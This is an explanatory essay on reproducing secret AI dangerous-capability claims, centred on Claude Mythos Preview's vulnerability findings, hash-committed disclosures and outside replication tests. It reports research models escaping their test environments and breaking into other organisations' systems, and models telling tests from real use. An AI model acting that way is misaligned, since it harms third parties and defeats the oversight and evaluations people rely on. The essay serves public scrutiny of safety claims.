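# Secret claims about dangerous AI capabilities: can they be reproduced, and should they be believed?

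## Why science asks for replication, and what secrecy takes away

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find security flaws in software and exploit them on its own. The public had no access to the model. According to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026), researchers who wanted to investigate the claim commissioned tests from Anthropic itself.

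The announcement is a dangerous-capability claim, meaning a statement that an AI model can or cannot do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a pathogen or taking over a computer network. AI companies make these claims when they release a model or hold one back, and governments make them about models they have tested. Often they withhold the tests, the data or the model because publishing them could itself do harm. The claims still affect decisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Whether such claims deserve belief depends partly on who makes them and partly on what any scientific result loses when outsiders cannot repeat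 or criticise the work.

### Terms

Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By this definition, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, and the danger depends on the user as well as the model. A model that explains uranium enrichment is little help to a person with no centrifuges but may be more help to a state that has them.

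An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, consisting of tasks, a way of prompting and equipping the model, and a scoring rule. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort testers use to get the model's best performance. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it must answer in one message may pass when it can run commands, read the errors and try again.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. Researchers measure it by comparing a group given the model with a group that lacks it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always show.

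An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. One example is a working attack on unpatched software. Companies report their tests in system cards, which accompany new models, and in risk reports, which give the company's argument about how risky a model is. A central question in many of these documents is whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the company has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards or not releasing the model.

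### What repetition and criticism do for a result

A scientific result starts as one group's claim, and others come to rely on it after people with no stake in it have tried to disprove it. In a reproduction, another team gets the same result with the original materials, such as the data, code or test questions. In a replication, another team tests the same claim with its own materials. (Some fields swap the two terms.) Reproduction catches errors in calculation and scoring, but it repeats any flaw in the materials. For example, if a test of expert virology contains questions that can be answered with a search engine, everyone who reruns it gets the same misleading score, whereas a team that writes its own questions might notice the problem.

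The errors that repetition catches are common, and most can arise without dishonesty. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 studies from leading journals. Although 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, only 36% of the repeats found one. Published results become biased in this way when researchers can choose among several analyses and journals prefer striking results. Fraud is rarer, and repetition alone seldom proves it. Around 2000 the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs published celebrated results on electronics made from organic molecules. Other laboratories failed to repeat them, which raised suspicion, but the case against Schön took hold when physicists noticed the same random noise in graphs of different experiments, which they could see only because the graphs had been published.

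Open criticism also catches conclusions that go beyond the data, even when the data are sound. Rerunning the experiment doesn't expose this error. To find it, a critic has to know exactly what the experimenters measured and how they drew their conclusion from it.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the ethos behind these practices in a 1942 essay. Two of his four norms bear directly on secret claims. Under communal ownership (Merton's word was "communism"), findings belong to the scientific community, discoverers keep only the credit, and secrecy breaks the rule. Under organised scepticism, scientists withhold belief until they have examined a claim by logical and empirical standards. The other two norms are universalism, which bars judging a claim by its author's identity, and disinterestedness. Later sociologists doubted that working scientists follow these norms. Ian Mitroff interviewed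 scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks and found that they also defended secrecy and stubborn commitment to their own theories. Even so, a stubborn or secretive researcher does limited damage as long as rivals can examine the evidence, and withholding a test removes that protection.

Machine learning made these practices formal only recently. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began a reproducibility programme with a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist for authors. Three other large conferences later adopted the checklist (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). These measures cover papers submitted to conferences, not the system cards that companies publish on their own websites.

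### Five things a developer can withhold

A developer may withhold the test items, the elicitation method, the raw results, the model or the threshold for concern, and some of these kinds of secrecy do more damage than others.

Without the test items, nobody can judge whether the test measures the capability named in its title. Outsiders also can't tell whether the questions were in the model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization rather than the skill the developer reports. The developer could address this second problem without revealing any questions, by measuring how much the test overlaps with the training data and publishing the figure.

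If testers withhold their elicitation method, outsiders cannot criticise how hard they tried to draw out the model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It also cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected scores on some tasks much more than changing the model version did. A reader who knows only the score and the model's name may therefore be missing most of the explanation for the score.

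Raw results are the transcripts of what the model did and its score on each item. Critics who see only an average cannot find wrongly marked answers or successes that depended on a tester's hint, and they cannot work out how uncertain the average is.

Withholding the model does the most to prevent replication. Other teams can write their own questions and prompts if they lack the originals, but they cannot test a model they cannot run. Access is also a matter of degree. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time, and an outside tester can have much of one and little of another.

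The threshold matters because most claims that reach the public are conclusions. "The model scored 40% on a virology test" describes a result, while "The model does not give meaningful help with biological weapons" includes a judgement about how much help would be meaningful. Without the threshold and the reasons for it, nobody can dispute that judgement, even with every transcript. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that developers almost never publish the reasoning behind the threshold for claims that an outside team found no uplift above it. A weapon-maker would probably learn little from most such reasoning, although a very detailed threshold could point to the steps that matter.

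### Claims of presence and claims of absence

A presence claim is that a model has a dangerous capability, and an absence claim is that the model lacks it or stays below a stated threshold.

One convincing demonstration can establish a presence claim. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once without help, it can do so, however often it fails elsewhere. But the demonstration may be misleading. A human may have supplied the hard step, the target may have been less well defended than the announcement implied, or the developer may have generalised from a few picked successes. Some demonstrations leave little room for such doubts. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* discusses the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 alongside new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that outsiders could check. A mathematician can verify such a proof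 without access to the model, though the proof does not show how much human help the system had. A software flaw is nearly as good as evidence once its discoverer can reveal it, since other people can run the attack. In biology, the equivalent would be a laboratory demonstration that nobody should want widely repeated.

A single demonstration cannot establish that a model lacks a capability. The evidence for such a claim is failed attempts, which are only as informative as the effort behind them. Suppose testers set a model a task *n* times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the probability of that record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, the true success rate could therefore still be about 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made 100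 attempts would have roughly a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also applies only to the elicitation methods the testers used. Better tools or another month of work could raise *p*, and the number of past failures does not limit by how much.

More than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), says that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Its example is a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. This was more a failure of safeguards than a hidden skill, but testers had missed it in the same way. The problem has since grown worse because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn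 that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

Outside testers work under even tighter limits. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage cap. The short time hardly matters if a team finds a dangerous capability, but it may be the reason a team finds nothing.

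To assess a presence claim, a critic therefore most needs the demonstration and the raw record of how the model did it, whereas assessing an absence claim requires the elicitation method, the hours spent and the threshold. A developer that publishes only "we found no significant uplift" leaves out nearly everything a critic needs to judge that claim.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this material is dangerous. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains expert questions about making pathogens, with the correct answers. A list of unrepaired software flaws would show attackers what to target. Song and colleagues favour sharing a good deal of safety research, even between competitors, but they make an exception for methods that draw *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system, since the technique that works best for a tester would also work best for an attacker. Replication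 carries a risk here that it lacks in psychology, because each team that independently confirms a recipe for harm then has the recipe. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds details can release them later.

Some reasons for secrecy have nothing to do with weapons. Published test questions end up in the training data of later models and are then useless as tests. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, though that is a weaker reason to deny the public evidence about its own safety. The best practical argument may be that if companies had to publish everything or say nothing, some warnings would never be made public. A company that discovers an alarming capability ought to say so, even if it can't yet say much more.

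Evidence kept from the public can still be shown to some critics. Governments use cleared reviewers, experts authorised to see and judge classified work. In an external audit, outsiders examine a company's claims using non-public evidence, and an embedded evaluator does this from inside the company with access close to an employee's. A company can also publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from a hidden text. When the text is released, anyone can use the code to check that it has not changed. Vishwarupe and colleagues want conferences to sort claims into three tiers by how much of the evidence others can examine.

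### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe and colleagues say that in most of machine learning, more consequential claims face a stronger expectation that others can rerun the work. They argue that this relation often reverses for claims about the safety of the most advanced models, and they call this the "evidential inversion". Their scale runs from ordinary image-recognition results, which have public code and a fixed test set, to the conclusions about society-wide risk in companies' model documentation, whose reproducibility they rate as near zero. These ratings are the team's own judgement, not a measurement, and come from a paper that argues for reform.

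In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz also complained that the most important findings about frontier AI are the hardest to verify. Holz was responding to several disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but wrote that outside them "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". That is slightly too strong for at least one case. Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's models broke into, had its own logs and reported reconstructing more than 17,000 events from them, according to CSIS. Those logs are independent evidence of the intrusion, but they cannot show what the models did inside OpenAI before they got out, or how OpenAI had set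 up the test.

The broadest figures on disclosure come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information a developer might disclose about its flagship model. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The low score is better evidence than the fall since 2024, because the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. The team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged from the previous edition, made several stricter and added companies that scored badly.

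The entries on testing bear most closely on secret claims:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those evaluations | 2 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the risk evaluations | 1 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |

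IBM, which scored 95 overall, was the only company with a reproducible risk evaluation. Its Granite 3.3 model is openly downloadable and intended for business customers, so IBM had less to lose by publishing the tests than a company whose model might alarm people.

Some evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as pathogen questions and working exploits, is itself dangerous to publish. This partly explains why the gravest claims come with the least public evidence, and some of that pattern would remain even if every company were perfectly candid. But it doesn't explain why no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its tests, or why six disclose no thresholds, since disclosing either wouldn't give anyone a weapon. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that capability scores help sell a model, while published risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

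## Claude Mythos Preview: thousands of software flaws nobody else could see

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model and most of the evidence for its capabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. The post also said that Anthropic knew of thousands of other flaws of high or critical severity, but it gave no details because over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired.

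### Flaws, attacks and the rules for publishing them

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working attack on that weakness, for example to crash a machine or take it over. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that an attacker could trigger from another computer. It failed to exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans, because Linux's other defences blocked it. It did write exploits that give an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it, some of which chain up to four vulnerabilities.

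Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this skill at writing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The target was a stand-in for one browser process, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over a user's computer.

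Anthropic initially gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws before attackers have comparable models. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In May it changed its rules to let partners share their findings outside the programme, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the same month, explains that the public still had no access because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to a successor.

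The details of individual flaws fell under an older convention, coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability privately tells the people who maintain the software (often volunteers, in open-source projects), gives them time to write a patch, and publishes the details later. In 2026 Anthropic allowed 90 days from the report, and generally another 45 days after a patch so that users could install it. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90 days to 30 for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest. This kind of secrecy can end because a flaw is much less dangerous once users have patched it, whereas a recipe for a pathogen seldom becomes less dangerous with time.

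A few flaws were already public in April, and outsiders could check those thoroughly. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer reported which stretch of data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the stretch but not the start. An attacker could send a start so far out of range that the arithmetic wrapped around, and OpenBSD then treated one number as both below one limit and above another. This was supposed to be impossible, and it made OpenBSD write to an invalid address and crash. Anyone who reads the source code can follow this argument without using the model or trusting Anthropic.

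Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system. The exploit lets an attacker anywhere on the internet take full control of certain file servers. Carlini and colleagues argue that the model cannot have found unknown flaws by remembering them, since the training data can't have contained them. In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer (2026) disputes this for the FreeBSD flaw, saying that MIT had repaired the same shared code in 2007 and that the model's training data included the repair. If so, the discovery was partly recall, although the flaw was still open in FreeBSD and the exploit still worked.

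Anthropic had picked these examples from the few it was free to discuss. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the evidence "a highlight reel". Carlini and colleagues said the exploits they could describe were the simplest ones and so understated the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported that the model was more capable than earlier ones, but it tested the model on set exercises and could not confirm that it had found thousands of flaws in real software.

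### Sealing a finding in advance

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that readers would find some of their claims hard to verify. To hold Anthropic to them, they published 15 hash commitments. A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The one they used, a version of SHA-3, gives a code of 56 characters. Suppose that the whole finding is the three letters "abc":

1. Anthropic writes the finding down: abc.
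2. It computes the SHA-3 code of that text, which begins e642824c.
3. It publishes the code and keeps the text to itself.
4. Once the maintainers have patched the flaw, it publishes the text.
5. Anyone can now compute the code of the published text. If all 56 characters match, this is the text from step 1. Changing a single letter would have produced a completely different code.

The method relies on two properties of the function. First, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code except by guessing texts and computing their codes. Guessing would work for "abc", but a real report contains far too much technical detail to guess. Second, nobody, including Anthropic, can feasibly construct two texts with the same code, because for this version of SHA-3 the search would take on the order of 2^112 attempts. A match therefore proves that the text existed when Anthropic published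 the code and that nobody has altered it since.

The code does not prove that the text is true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the sealed files could be empty. None of the 15 is, because the code of an empty file begins 6b4e0342 and none of theirs does, but a file with one false sentence in it would also pass that check. Someone still has to reproduce a flaw to learn whether it is real, and work out what an attacker could do with it to learn whether it is serious. The 15 documents are also weak evidence about the thousands of other findings, since Anthropic chose which ones to include. Anthropic has promised to open the files, but the deadline runs from the day it reports a flaw to the maintainers, so a finding it has not yet reported can stay sealed.

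### The public ledger

On 22 May Anthropic extended the method to a public dashboard and ledger of flaws in open-source software. The dashboard opened with 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported in 281 projects, according to Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Each ledger entry is the code of one finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the sealed text includes the project, the flaw's location, its severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. At first the public sees only the code and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity when it reports the flaw, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the text and check it against the code.

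The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the codes. Anthropic (2026) warns on the dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the code. Outsiders can rely only on the date someone outside Anthropic first saw the code. Critics can still use the ledger. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was missing, though it appears in the November version.

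The dashboard gave these totals on 2 November 2026, for Mythos Preview and other Claude models together:

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

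A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude found, before anyone has checked it, so 37,966 is not a count of vulnerabilities. The 1.7% is not a success rate, because maintainers rarely patch a flaw they haven't heard about. They had patched 12.4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, sorted the ledger's 7,349 entries by status. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the counts. Anthropic had reported 5,083 findings, was still holding 193, had marked 1,654 as duplicates of its own findings and had withdrawn 419. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders cannot tell whether it was false, was already known or only needed an edit, because any change to the text produces a new code and a new entry.

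### Why the 94.2% stops at the reviewed findings

The firms judged 6,009 of 6,376 findings valid, or 94.2%. They had not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. Including the 6,009 already judged valid, the total number of real flaws would be about 35,800 if 94.2% of the unreviewed candidates are real, and about 12,300 if 20% are.

The firms' review doesn't settle *p* because the candidates weren't selected at random. Anthropic gives priority to those that look most severe. The review's rate could be too high if severe flaws are easier to confirm, or too low if the model exaggerates them more often. The kind of flaw also matters. Most of the flaws in the April post were memory errors, which a standard tool detects almost perfectly when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues say they have no such tool for logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong people. If logic errors are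 more common among the unreviewed candidates, *p* is probably lower.

"Valid" is also a broad category that includes real bugs already reported by someone else and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls it odd that the rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. The definition largely explains this, because a duplicate still counts as a true positive.

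The share of reports found valid was much lower for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. According to VulnCheck, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. That makes 24% of the 25 assessed reports valid, far below 94.2%, though one heavily examined project can't represent the 680 on the dashboard.

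Severity ratings diverge in a similar way. On the dashboard, Claude's ratings exactly match the firms' for 88% of 1,868 findings. Agreement is lower for the 302 findings Claude rated critical, of which the firms rated 170 the same. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply project-specific severity rules that Claude does not see.

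In May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The model had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4%, at that severity, and Anthropic applied this rate to the whole group. That was more careful than applying the "valid" rate to every candidate, since reviewers had covered 28% of the group, but it still assumed that they would confirm the rest at the same rate.

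A random sample would be better. If the firms reviewed 400 candidates drawn at random from the unreviewed ones, they would know *p* to within about five percentage points, at 95% confidence. This would take about a sixteenth of the reviewing they have already done, and publishing the result would not reveal any flaws. In April, Schneier and Lie asked for a similar figure, the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output.

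### Unchecked reports and slow patches

The outside firms checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63%, without that check, and warns on the dashboard that these may contain false positives. In April, Carlini and colleagues had written that contractors would validate every report by hand before it went out, and that Anthropic would announce any change to its process in advance. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted reports, which it said maintainers had requested. The November dashboard lists such requests as only one of the circumstances in which Anthropic skips the check. Anthropic probably changed its process because of the backlog. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked" on human validation. The new service scans projects at their maintainers'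 request and leaves the maintainers to sort the results.

Several critics have taken the low number of patches as a sign that the findings are poor. In June, Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that something about the data was "fishy". In November, VulnCheck called 217 fixes a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this figure counts only the ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas the dashboard counts 629 patched findings. VulnCheck adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes after early September, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity reported that month.

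Even the larger number is weak evidence of how many findings are false. A false finding gets no patch, but neither does a real flaw that Anthropic hasn't reported or one that is waiting in a volunteer's backlog. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. If most of the reported flaws stay unpatched long after their deadlines, that will be some evidence that maintainers don't consider them important. Patches are stronger evidence that flaws do matter, because a maintainer who changes the code has normally looked at the problem and has no stake in Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic calls the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives.

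### The charge of self-grading

Ottenheimer wrote in June that the headline was "self-graded", since people had verified only 1,752 of 23,019 findings and Anthropic had shown only 75 fixes. This compares flaws rated high or critical (the 1,752 and the 75) with candidates of every severity (the 23,019). But the charge of self-grading is partly fair, because Claude proposed each flaw and rated its severity, and in the April work another copy of Mythos Preview selected which reports to keep.

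Anthropic answers on the dashboard that six outside firms reproduce the flaws they review and judge their severity independently, and that anyone can check the details it later publishes against the sealed codes. This is a fair answer for the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed, though Anthropic engaged the firms and decides what to send them. Claude alone has graded most of the rest so far.

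There is less evidence from people Anthropic did not hire, but it is harder to dismiss. VulnCheck did its own search of public records and found 442 entries attributable to Anthropic in CVE, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck has been one of the programme's harshest critics and had no reason to inflate that number. The entries are enough to establish that Claude models find many real flaws. There is less evidence for the April claim of *thousands* of high and critical flaws. The firms rated 1,411 findings high or critical, but their published ratings cover fewer than a third of the findings they have judged valid.

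In May Anthropic made an even larger claim, that it and its Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities, most of them in the partners' own software. There is no public list of these vulnerabilities. KIberblick notes that when companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find flaws in their own products and quietly patch them, the flaws do not appear in Anthropic's records, so outsiders cannot count them.

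## What outside tests showed about the cyber claims

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because earlier models were much worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, outsiders without access to Mythos Preview could still test how well earlier models did, because anyone could run those models and Anthropic had published a few of the flaws. If cheap models found the same flaws, Mythos Preview might still be as capable as Anthropic said, but withholding it would do less to slow attackers.

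### Other models on the same flaws

Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, describes one such test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, explained where its input came from and asked eight smaller models to assess it in a single answer, without tools. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments companies charge for). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model gave the full published explanation, but another concluded that the code was secure.

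These models had much less to do than Mythos Preview, which had to search whole programs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's task to telling a needle from a single straw. Some of Fort's prompts also contained hints. In one, Fort told the models to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is how the OpenBSD flaw works.

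A model that searches for vulnerabilities also has to avoid flagging sound code. After Fort published, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. Three models were wrong about the repaired code every time, so their success on the vulnerable version is almost no evidence that they understood the code.

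Fort called the results an upper bound on what these models could do in an unaided search, and did not dispute that Mythos Preview was highly capable. Others repeated the finding without those caveats. The essay on Schneier on Security said AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples, though AISLE had tested only two. The Decoder went further with the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

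On 17 April the code-scanning company Semgrep published *Needles and haystacks* (2026), which tested five publicly available models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without hints. Semgrep gave each model the whole file containing each flaw, eight times on each file, and none of the 80 runs produced a complete, correct finding. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run. Semgrep's summary that no model finds the flaws "without extremely revealing hints" therefore fits the whole-file test better than the single-function test. Semgrep also writes that the DeepSeek model failed all eight runs on the FreeBSD function, but its published run-by-run table shows that the model identified the right function in four.

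Fort had by then answered the needle objection with a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*. The scanner sends every file in a program to a cheap model, with prompts tuned to memory errors, and then asks a model several times whether each suspected flaw is real. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired version only once. Fort doesn't claim in the post to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way. Fort also tried the scanner on OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had discovered earlier, and reported detailed results for the one it detected most reliably. Fort said the scanner would probably miss many of the others.

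Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as agents that could read the rest of the program. The model under test divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then reviewed each one. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Neither fully identified the flaws in two other programs, FFmpeg and wolfSSL. The title of Vidoc's write-up, *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, overstates the results, which Vidoc calls mixed in the text.

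The three setups gave quite different results for the same two models:

| Setup | Model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, plain prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 runs |
| Whole file, plain prompt | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Whole file, tuned scanner | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | no result given |
| File divided among agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
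| File divided among agents | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Scoring rules differ between the rows, but elicitation probably explains most of the variation. Semgrep's result is a claim that a capability is absent, based on little effort. Eight straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 31%, and Anthropic had run many attempts in parallel. AISLE and Vidoc knew which file contained the flaw when they designed their tests, and both had a commercial reason to argue that the system around a model matters more than the model.

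The work created by false alarms is harder to see in these tests. An independent security researcher reran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two downloadable models and published the results as *System Over Model, Tested*. Both models seemed to miss the flaw on the first run. On repetition, one found it 17 times out of 17 and the other kept it in 11 of 14 attempts, so a single run would have given the wrong answer about both. One of those first runs also produced 30 supposedly valid findings, only one of which was a real defect. A further automated check cut the list to five. Fort's own scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel left hundreds of findings, of which AISLE examined the top 30 to 40. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one real bug among them. All of this work cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time.

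AISLE and Vidoc didn't test exploits. Fort asked the models how an attack might work but never ran one, and Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's full attack. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* reports that a project run by the firm Calif.io had Opus 4.6 write two working exploits for the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours, nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So the older model could exploit this particular flaw, although it had a description to start from because FreeBSD had already published the flaw.

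### Reports from people who used it

Maintainers and companies that had Mythos Preview run on their own code could report what it found. Daniel Stenberg expected a long list of findings for curl, but his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports just one vulnerability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI, adds that the flaw was of low severity and came with four false positives. Stenberg saw no sign that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools curl had used before.

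Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so earlier tools may have left little to find. That can explain only part of the result, because the code that Mythos Preview examined presumably contained some of the flaws found later. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a later release fixed 18 more flaws, four of medium and 14 of low severity, which a community effort had discovered after the Mythos result.

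The companies in Project Glasswing were more impressed. In the reports that Epoch AI collected, Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that advanced models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare saw few false positives, and Amazon's cloud division found the model better than its predecessors. Epoch AI also counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in the public records of 21 organisations. The totals exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May.

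These partners know their own software and have no obvious reason to invent flaws in it. But Anthropic chose them and offered them usage credits, they knew which model they were using, and they were searching harder than usual. Palo Alto Networks also described several models together, including OpenAI's. A blind test would remove most of these problems. Testers would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, and reviewers would judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. Without that comparison, a partner that found hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview may not know how many it would have found with Opus 4.6.

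AISLE counted that spring's FreeBSD security advisories and found three that credited AISLE and three that credited Anthropic. The count uses public records, but it's very small and doesn't show how much either company spent.

### Two models with one name

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview and to tests that Anthropic did not write. AISI is a research body inside the British government's science department, founded in 2023 to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI. It says it studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. It has no model to sell, and it can give different companies' models the same tests.

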